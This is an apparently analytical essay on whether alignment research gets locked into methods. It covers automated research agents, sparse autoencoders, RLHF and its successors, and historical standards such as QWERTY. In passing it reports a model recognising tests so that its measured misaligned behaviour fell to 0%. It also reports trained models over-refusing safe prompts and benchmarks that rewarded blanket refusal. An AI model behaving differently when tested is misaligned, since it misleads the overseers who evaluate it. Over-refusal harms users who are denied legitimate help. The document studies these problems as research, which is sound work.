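The audit used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the responses. The agents didn't optimise for the audit in these runs. On sycophancy, the more novel method got a better score but did worse in the audit, barely improving on the untrained model. On power seeking, the two methods had the same score, but the novel one was far safer in the audit. With one run per failure, these results could be due to chance. They do show that two methods can have the same leaderboard score and still differ a lot in what people care about, in which case agents that follow the leaderboard have no reason to prefer the better one.

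It's also unclear whether the novelty judge got agents to change method families. The judge approved surprising combinations of known techniques as well as new mechanisms, and Chen and colleagues did not report entropy for these runs.

Finally, for sycophancy, they removed parts of the harness and compared the best score after 150 methods. The full system closed 23.3% of the gap. It closed 17.1% without the forum and leaderboard, when the five agents couldn't see each other's results. It closed 29.4% with the literature survey but no internet, and 20.7% with neither the survey nor the internet.

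Taken at face value, the figures show that sharing results helps, as Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations would predict for a problem where the better method is easy to recognise. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same system differ by more than these gaps. They also report only scores, so we can't tell whether agents without a forum explored more families or whether agents without a survey looked beyond the standard papers, both of which would be very useful to know.

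### Why distinct directions helped in April and not in August

The two studies seem to disagree about giving each agent a different starting point, but they tested quite different things:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
| What each agent received | A vague direction | A complete method |
| Shared starting material | Code for earlier methods | A survey of the literature |
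| Workflow | Left to the agents | A fixed loop |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| Variety among agents | Stayed high | Gone within about 20 proposals |
| Effect on the score | Much higher | None detectable |

The most likely explanation is that a direction gives an agent more to try than a single method does. An agent that begins with "use interpretability tools" can try a dozen things without leaving its assigned area. An agent that begins with a complete method can test it, see that another agent has a higher score, and move on. Dropping a mediocre method is the right decision, but the agent may then abandon the whole family of methods because of one example. The April development notes are consistent with this explanation, since specific ideas did worse than vague directions there too, although Claude had written those ideas.

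The August loop may also have made the agents converge faster. Each proposal began in a fresh session, where the agent read the survey and the whole team's ranked results. The April agents had a forum too, so sharing alone can't explain the difference. But they chose when to read it, and could spend longer developing an idea before comparing it with anyone else's.

Another possibility is that variety helped more in April because the obvious approach was worse. The undirected agents ended up using self-training, which left plenty of room for improvement on weak-to-strong supervision. If the standard methods for jailbreaks are already close to the best that half an hour of training allows, a team loses little by converging on them. The August agents also used a newer model and had a survey of the literature, so they may have needed less help finding good families of methods.

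The April result may also be partly luck, because it rests on one team per condition. The August comparison is better replicated but covers only one failure. We can't tell from these studies why their results differ, because task, model, workflow and type of guidance all changed between them. The obvious next experiment is to give the August system vague directions, with several teams per condition and more than one failure. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that different starting points help when agents stay with them long enough to find something, but not when the starting points disappear after 20 proposals.

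### The fixed question, score and budget

In both studies, people chose the alignment problem, the benchmarks and the amount of training. The agents could change the method and, within the rules, the data. The experiments therefore test whether agents move between method families when the score is fixed. They can't show whether agents would replace the problem, the benchmarks or the amount of training, for instance by arguing that a sycophancy benchmark measures the wrong thing or that a problem needs a week of training before any method looks promising. An agent that reached either conclusion couldn't act on it.

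One of the August experiments shows the harm this does when the frame is poor. Three teams of eight agents tried to reduce compliance with jailbreaks, and each team saw only its own benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on those benchmarks, but each team's winning method made almost no difference on average on the tests the team had not seen. Two of the benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing more requests of every kind, and a separate check had to reject methods that did this. More exploration would not have helped these agents much, because they would have judged every new family of methods by the same narrow benchmark. Chen and colleagues discovered the problem because they had other benchmarks to compare with.

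The winning methods for all ten failures passed the full set of tests even though they made the target model worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check didn't reject them because, with samples of this size, it only catches drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. An agent working under that check has no incentive to look for a method family that avoids the damage.

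The trial in the August study that most resembles how a company might use automated researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In a Petri audit of all ten failures, Sonnet's best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But to limit the resources each attempt used, Chen and colleagues let the agent create only training data and barred it from proposing new training methods. The agent therefore couldn't have switched to a better family of methods even if it had known of one, although in the study's sycophancy runs on a small model, the choice of training method had mattered far more than the data.

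## What happened to sparse autoencoders and RLHF after tools were built for them

Unlike these agents, human alignment researchers have been free to drop a method, change the score or give up on a question. SAEs and RLHF both had good tools within a few years, and researchers then had reasons to leave each method. The two cases show what researchers did when leaving a method meant giving up some of its tools.

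### Building tools for SAEs

Interest in SAEs grew rapidly after October 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used them to split the activations of a very small language model into thousands of features, many of them understandable to people. In May 2024, Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

Other early results suggested practical uses for SAEs. Researchers used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features that a preference model had learned, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. But according to Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, each of these studies looked at a single example, and they varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also noted that researchers had published surprisingly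 few negative results.

Meanwhile the tools got much better. In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs (Nanda, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduced a design with a better trade-off between using few features and reconstructing activations accurately. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, while Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, published short descriptions of what the features seem to respond to.

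SAEBench was the last of these tools to be released. Karvonen and colleagues adapted its training code from an existing library, dictionary_learning, and one of them built a results browser on Neuronpedia. By March 2025, a newcomer could download trained SAEs, look up their features, train a new variant and score it against the others. That month, the Google DeepMind team announced that it was moving away from SAE research.

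### The comparisons that SAEs lost

One of the results that led to this decision came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a January paper from Stanford. It compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. The methods had to detect each concept in a text and steer a Gemma 2 model to include it in its answers. The detection score was AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

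| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means separately averages the activations for texts with the concept and texts without it, then uses the direction from one average to the other. This very simple method beat SAEs on both tasks. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so they had some interest in showing that existing methods fell short.

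Much of SAEs' poor detection score comes from Neuronpedia's feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead of these descriptions to pick the best feature for each concept, SAEs closed 90% of their gap to difference in means. But anyone with labelled examples can use difference in means directly, and the features picked this way were no better for steering.

In February, Kantamneni and colleagues reported similar results for classifiers trained on SAE features. On average, these did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy, where the researchers had expected SAEs to help. In a post titled *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

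At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (March 2025) tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts that used jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

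Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations generalized best, with an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new data. A classifier with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that Gemma Scope's SAEs had seen too little chat text, but training them further on chats closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the originals, so the SAE was losing information that the task needed.

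SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An SAE feature that responds to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this flaw before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found this kind of flaw with simpler methods too.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were persuaded to change direction by the combination of several negative results from different groups and a lack of convincing positive ones, and that their own results alone would not have been enough. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", but did not call SAEs useless or promise to give them up.

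### How long the change took

The Google DeepMind team changed direction 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, 11 months after making SAEs its main goal, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, and about two months after AxBench came out. The people with the most invested in SAEs were among the first to publish evidence against them. Seven of the eight people who wrote the March report had also coauthored the Gated SAE paper, and two of those seven, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were among Kantamneni's coauthors.

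That's fast by the standards of most sciences, but the team could have made the comparison as soon as it had decent SAEs, because people had used linear probes on language models for years before anyone trained an SAE on one. Looking back that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted to "significant tactical errors". During 2024, the team judged its progress by how accurately its SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. New designs kept improving this score, but nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. The team learned much more once it switched to proxy tasks, which test something people want to do for its own sake, such as detecting harmful prompts.

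So good researchers spent about a year working on a score that was easy to improve, roughly as Wentworth's account of easy problems would predict. It's harder to say whether the tools contributed. They made it easy to test new SAE designs, but also to test SAEs against other methods. Wu and colleagues chose their models partly because trained SAEs already existed for them, and Smith and colleagues started from Gemma Scope as well. Without those releases, the negative results would have taken more work and probably come later.

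### What interpretability researchers use now

Simple methods took over much of the practical work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. His team adopted a new rule that they would first try prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and design a new method only if those failed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists this approach, called pragmatic interpretability, as a separate research agenda.

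*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses an example from Anthropic to explain the appeal. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the original figure had been too low.

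Anthropic researchers also produced a more ambitious replacement. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July. It improves on the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that reads an activation as if it were about to become the model's next word. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix $J$. For an activation $h$, the lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

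$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J h))$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For example, when Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied a sentence about a painting, the top word was "orange".

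Unlike an SAE, the lens needs no trained dictionary, because its directions come from the model's own vocabulary and are already named. It captures at most 10% of the variation in activations, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct all of it. Gurnee and colleagues evaluated the lens partly through interventions. They asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the activations for those of another answer. Swapping only the part that the lens captures put the new answer among the model's top five on 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so on only 5%, even though the rest held about 93% of the variation. In its basic form, the lens misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to write.

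Subhash Kantamneni, who co-led the negative study of SAE probes, co-wrote the paper. But this work still uses SAEs. Gurnee and colleagues describe activations as sums of a few active features, and use the lens to break down SAE features as well as activations.

### Who kept SAEs, and which tools survived

Many people still work on SAEs. *CE-Bench* (2025) introduced another SAE benchmark six months after the Google DeepMind report. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* applied SAEs to a network that had learned a simple task by reinforcement learning, and found some interpretable features and many that never became active. Google DeepMind itself has released Gemma Scope 2, which Chanin cites in his audit.

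Some papers dispute the negative results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to AxBench with a subtitle saying that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and reports steering results on Gemma 2 9B with text from Stack Exchange forums. Earlier work had argued that SAEs steer well with the right features. That is compatible with Wu and colleagues' warning that poor feature descriptions were partly to blame for the negative results, although their own attempt to select better features did not improve steering.

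Others want SAEs for something that probes can't do. Smith and colleagues were still excited about using them to investigate mysterious failures, and Peng and colleagues similarly argue for using them to discover unknown concepts. It is unclear how many researchers have reasons like these and how many continue because they already know the tools, since researchers rarely give familiarity as a reason in their papers.

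More general tools survived better. Neuronpedia began as a place to look up features and now also hosts Jacobian lens results for open models. AxBench is method-neutral, so *Steering LLMs?* could use its ratings to defend the method that had performed poorly on it. SAE training code is less useful to a researcher who uses only probes. Trained SAEs are tied to one method, but they can help people who want to drop it as well as people who want to improve it. Gemma Scope, for example, was useful for rejecting SAEs.

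### How RLHF changed

RLHF has had tools for longer than sparse autoencoders have, and it changed piece by piece. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), an announcement for a widely used library of training code, describes how one arrangement came to look standard. It combined the model in training, a frozen copy of it, a learned reward model, freshly sampled answers and PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Researchers have since shown that they can replace or remove several of these parts.

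| Approach | What changed | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback on written principles, from 2022 | A model makes some of the comparisons | Reward model, sampling, policy-gradient training |
| DPO, from 2023 | No reward model, no sampling during training | Preference pairs, frozen copy |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, widespread from 2024 | A program gives the reward | Sampling, policy-gradient training |

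The best-known version of AI feedback is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model replaced human judges in using them to decide which of two answers was less harmful. People still judged helpfulness. Developers later gave written principles a larger role. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, the model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about it before answering, but a judge model still scores its answers against that policy.

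DPO removed much more of the machinery. Hugging Face observes that parts which had looked fundamental suddenly looked optional. Then reinforcement learning returned for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. One popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

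Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, then $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are both 0.5, so the correct answers get $A_i = 1$ and the wrong ones get $-1$. Comparing rewards within the group replaces another network that PPO needed to estimate how well the model would do.

Training on checkable tasks is a bigger break with RLHF in one respect, because it doesn't use anyone's preferences. But a program that checks proofs can't detect whether a model is flattering its user. This training mostly took over tasks with a right answer, while much of alignment still relied on preferences and principles.

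All of these approaches adjust a model's behaviour after pretraining, using judgements of its answers from a crowdworker, a reward model, another language model with a list of principles, or a piece of code. Gurnee and colleagues describe a small departure called counterfactual reflection training. It also happens after pretraining, but it targets what the model would say about a situation instead of what it does there. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly.

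### A library that expected change

TRL is a good place to look for lock-in because users download it about 3 million times a month and other popular training tools depend on it. The library now offers more than 75 methods. PPO once defined the field, but TRL lists its PPO trainer as experimental, while DPO, GRPO and reward modelling have stable trainers. So the library has stayed in use even though PPO is no longer central.

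Hugging Face attributes this to a deliberate choice. Reward models looked essential under PPO, became optional with DPO, and returned as checking programs, so code that assumed their original form would by now have been "obsolete twice over". The developers therefore give each method its own code, even when two methods are nearly identical. They accept more duplicated code to avoid shared structures that would force new methods to fit old assumptions.

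The library still favours established methods to some extent. A method moves from experimental to stable if enough people use it to justify the maintenance, and people presumably prefer stable methods. This is a mild version of Arthur's increasing returns. Every method in the library trains an existing model, so an alignment team that wanted to change the pretraining data would get little help from it.

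Hugging Face is now preparing TRL for AI agents. It plans to have the library detect problems during training and report them in a form agents can act on. One planned warning is for graphics memory that is mostly unused, which would help with almost any kind of training. Another is for groups whose rewards are nearly identical. In GRPO, $s$ is then close to zero and there is little to learn from, so the warning includes advice to revisit the reward function. This advice is useful but exists only for methods that compare rewards within a group. An agent that tries an unfamiliar method would have to work out for itself what is going wrong.

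### Preference data from 2022

The data changed much less than the algorithms did. In 2022, Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from its models. In 2024, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used HH to train a reward model. In March 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used HH and two other datasets to test a new kind of preference optimisation, and called HH "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

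The Helpful and Harmless dataset has serious flaws as a source of training data for harmlessness. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked about a tenth of the answers that crowdworkers had preferred as more harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the model had failed to give a proper answer, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The other 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and each only once, but even large errors would leave the acceptable share low.

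They then used DPO to train three older models on the data. When trained on only the helpful part, GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing training examples with such identity terms lowered its overall refusal rate for safe prompts to 23%, but didn't help one of the other two models.

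By late 2024, the paper behind the dataset had over 1,000 citations, and people had trained more than 200 models on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed 100 of the most relevant citing papers and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare optimisation methods or cited the paper as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable cost of safety, whereas the dataset's creators had presented it as a limitation of their data. This limitation may have influenced whether researchers thought a model could be both helpful and harmless.

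These figures describe published research. Large AI companies collect their own preference data, and may have replaced it many times since 2022.

### Whether either method was locked in

For detecting known concepts, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) meet two of the three conditions for lock-in, because linear probes were available and worked better. But past investment did not keep the Google DeepMind team from moving away from SAEs, and the delay in doing so seems to have come mainly from using the wrong score. For discovering unknown concepts, it isn't clear that a better alternative exists, so continued work on SAEs for that purpose is not lock-in.

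RLHF's algorithms also show little sign of lock-in. Researchers moved to DPO within about a year of its publication, even though it made their reward-model code unnecessary. A team starting today with no existing code would probably still choose to train against judged answers in some form, because doing so takes little compute compared with pretraining and clearly changes behaviour.

The HH dataset comes closest to lock-in. Probably no one starting from scratch in 2026 would choose it to study harmlessness. Researchers use it largely because earlier papers did, and each new result makes the next comparison more convenient. That convenience is a legitimate benefit when comparing two optimisation algorithms, and the dataset's flaws may not matter much there. Its continued use looks a lot like lock-in if the goal is safer models, although switching datasets is easy and the harm is probably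 small.

One can read this history as evidence that the field corrects itself. Researchers tested a popular method against simple alternatives, published results they had hoped not to find, and changed their plans within months. Besides changing methods, Google DeepMind's team replaced its score and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of solving specific safety problems.

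A more sceptical reading is that researchers changed their methods but kept the underlying assumptions. Probes, steering vectors, SAEs and the Jacobian lens all treat concepts as directions in a model's activations, an assumption that Wu and colleagues call important to much of this work. Attribution-based parameter decomposition departs further from it than any of them. The successors to RLHF also still train on judgements of a finished model's answers. The new score has critics too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers try to pursue both understanding and measurable progress, they end up pursuing the metric at the expense of understanding. One commenter on Nanda's post, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability as a whole, complained that the approach had dominated for years and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

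Both readings describe the facts accurately, but the sceptical one does not establish lock-in, since a frame can also last because it works. The near-perfect linear probe for harmful intent is evidence that at least some important concepts correspond to directions, so researchers have a good reason to keep looking for them. To show that past investment preserves the frame, a critic would need to point to an available approach outside it that does better, and neither the SAE results nor the changes to RLHF include one. Researchers may still have searched too narrowly to find a better approach, but from the outside that would look much the same as a frame lasting because it works.

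### Whether automated researchers would do the same

People did all of this, and some of what made it possible might not carry over to agents. The important step in the SAE case was asking whether SAEs were useful for any task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Nothing in the SAE scores led the Google DeepMind team to ask this. An agent given AxBench's steering score would quickly find that prompting beats SAEs, much as Chen and colleagues' agents changed training methods when another one scored better, but an agent that had to raise its SAEBench score would keep improving SAEs. So whether agents abandon a method like this may depend mostly on whether someone gives them a test that can also score other methods.

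The team also relied on evidence from independent groups. Researchers at Stanford had no particular stake in SAEs and chose different tasks and baselines. Copies of one model may not be as independent, but they could run far more comparisons. Somebody could assign a few agents only to look for simple baselines that beat the laboratory's favourite method. These agents would need to be fairer than Kirgis and colleagues' drift-detection agent, which gave up on approaches after small tests. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their SAEs on chat data before concluding that the method was at fault.

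Speed may be the biggest difference. If agents had done the SAE work ten times faster, the period from *Towards Monosemanticity* to the March report would have been about seven weeks instead of 17 months. That is less than the roughly two months between AxBench and Google DeepMind's announcement. Agents could run the comparisons faster too, but people would still have to read the results, believe them and move staff and compute to something else. If that still took about two months, a laboratory could do at least as much work on a method after the first good evidence against it as before.

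## Historical cases of early standards that were kept or dropped

SAEs and RLHF are too recent to show whether a field will keep a method for decades after a better one becomes available. People who worry about lock-in therefore often cite older technologies, especially the typewriter keyboard. For each case, we need to know what people had invested in the standard, what the alternative was, whether it was better at the time, and what preserved or ended the standard. The hardest of these to establish is usually whether the alternative was better.

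### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that the typebars, the metal arms that print the letters, would jam less often. In 1873 the arms maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights, and its mechanics nearly finished the QWERTY layout within months. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout solved the jamming about as well as its designers could have managed with their resources, although the problem was temporary.

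*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. By David's account, people had invested very little in QWERTY at first. A machine cost $125, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon avoided typebar jams by doing without typebars. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

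David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an office if many typists knew its layout, and a layout was more worth learning if many offices used it. These are the increasing returns in Arthur's model, which David cites. He adds that keyboards were cheap for manufacturers to change but hard for typists to relearn, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

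People usually compare QWERTY with the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, retells the story for general readers and explains what was wrong with a Navy study of Dvorak's keyboard. In that study, fourteen typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words per minute. Eighteen typists given extra QWERTY training improved by only 28%. However, the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for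 the QWERTY group. This counted part of the QWERTY group's improvement as its starting speed, which by Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation cut its measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

The General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956) reported a better-controlled test. Ten government typists switched to Dvorak's keyboard and needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Earle Strong, the professor in charge, concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

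Strong's study is good evidence that an office full of trained typists should have kept QWERTY. It is weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should have learned, because its typists already had years of practice on one of them. The evidence on beginners is poor. Dvorak's own studies compared pupils of different ages and abilities, in different schools, who took different tests. Studies of hand and finger movements find differences of only a few percentage points between the keyboards. So even if a team with no typists and no typewriters would choose Dvorak's keyboard today, it would probably gain little, and the harm from any lock-in is small.

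Liebowitz and Margolis also note that QWERTY had real competition. In 1889 a typist using a Caligraph, which had a different layout, was reported to hold the speed record at 126 words a minute. In the 1930s, converting a typewriter to another keyboard cost only $5, and computer users can now change layouts in software, but few do. They conclude that no rival was good enough to justify a change. Their conclusion is plausible, but David would expect the same behaviour, because in his account the hardest thing to change is the layout typists have memorised.

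Laboratory evidence supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments by Hossain and Morgan (2009), who tested how often market participants stay with an inferior product and found no examples. But an experimental market has no workforce with years of training, and a product whose quality people can recognise is easier to abandon than a research method whose value is uncertain. David was still answering the sceptics two decades after his first paper, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (2005).

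### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argued that this design is widely considered inferior and dominates because the US Navy had developed it heavily for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light-water reactors were already entrenched.

John Lindberg describes the history in NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, a trade-press article that draws on Cowan. No design dominated in the first decade of civilian nuclear power, and gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win. Operators could refuel gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors while they were running, which made them suitable for producing weapons plutonium. The US Navy, which wanted an engine instead, tried both light water and liquid sodium as coolants, but the sodium-cooled reactor on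 the submarine USS Seawolf was less reliable. Rear-Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had great influence over the programme, strongly favoured light water.

Gas-cooled reactors led in early power stations but still lost to light-water reactors. This doesn't fit the simplest reading of Arthur's model, in which the technology with more early adopters pulls further ahead. It fits better if the Navy's development work is counted as part of light water's lead. An alignment method might also gain its lead outside alignment research. RLHF, for instance, also makes commercial chatbots more helpful, so companies would keep improving it even if alignment researchers stopped.

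Light water seems to have been the better choice for submarines. Whether it was worse for power stations is disputed, and depends on what one wants from a reactor. Lindberg criticises it for using fuel inefficiently and for its waste. Current practice classifies 96% of the content of spent fuel as waste, although other designs could use that material. But he notes that discoveries of more uranium made recycling less urgent, which weakens the case for a fuel-efficient design. He doesn't compare what electricity would have cost if other designs had received the same development, which would be hard to estimate.

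The reasons light water persisted are clearer. Operators learned to keep their reactors running more of the time, suppliers and customers benefited from using the same technology, and regulators developed their rules alongside it. Lindberg singles out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's highly prescriptive approach as a barrier to other designs. This seems a more worrying precedent for alignment than the keyboard. If a safety standard required developers to report results from one kind of test, they would still have to run that test even if automated researchers invented a better one.

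Cowan and Hultén, in a later paper on electric vehicles, named three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, and niche markets. Lindberg doubts that a crisis would help other reactor designs, because he thinks people who lost confidence in light-water reactors would probably give up nuclear power altogether. He has more hope for niches such as waste management or industrial heat, where a new design could prove itself before competing to supply electricity.

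### Neural networks and the hardware available to them

People can also get stuck with an old method without preferring it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that such lotteries have delayed progress by making successful ideas look like failures.

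Neural networks are one example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the basic training method and small working networks that recognised handwriting. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which is slow on an ordinary processor that does a few things at a time, but decades of investment had gone into those processors and their software. Companies designed graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, to draw video games. In 2012, a Google team used 1,000 machines for three days to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs.

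Before they had this hardware, neural networks were mostly no better than their rivals in practice. A researcher in 1995 who chose another method was usually right, given the computers and datasets of the time. This case therefore doesn't meet the requirement that a better alternative be available. It is closer to a failure of search, because researchers judged an idea by what it could do on equipment built for other purposes. New hardware ended the delay, and it came from an industry that had no interest in settling the argument. The half-hour training limit in Chen and colleagues' experiment was also a small hardware lottery, since it probably kept the agents away from reinforcement learning.

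GPUs may now be creating the same problem for other methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that as chips become more specialised, researchers could keep improving transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps. This example isn't very convincing, because text diffusion models often use transformers themselves and run on the same chips. A method that can't use fast matrix multiplication at all would be a better test, but nobody knows which such method is worth investing in.

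*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can shape hardware too, by writing algorithms and software for chips that are not yet widely available. This also gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips. But the paper cites Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm influences which new tools people develop, so researchers with unfashionable ideas will probably have the least influence over future chips.

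### Shared benchmarks in machine learning

A benchmark can become a standard. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts: a prediction task, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the money and authority to make benchmarking the norm in AI research, and this encouraged the shift from symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, to machine learning. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, then a graduate student, made sharing data much easier by putting a collection of datasets online.

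Researchers have since invested in the datasets, the code for scoring on them and, above all, thousands of published scores. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on dataset use with records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Researchers also often used datasets made for a different task.

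People can compare two methods only if they test them on the same data, so benchmarks are meant to produce some concentration, and it doesn't by itself show lock-in. Concentration is harmful when the popular dataset no longer measures what people care about. The borrowed datasets are a bad sign because a dataset made for one task may be a poor test of another.

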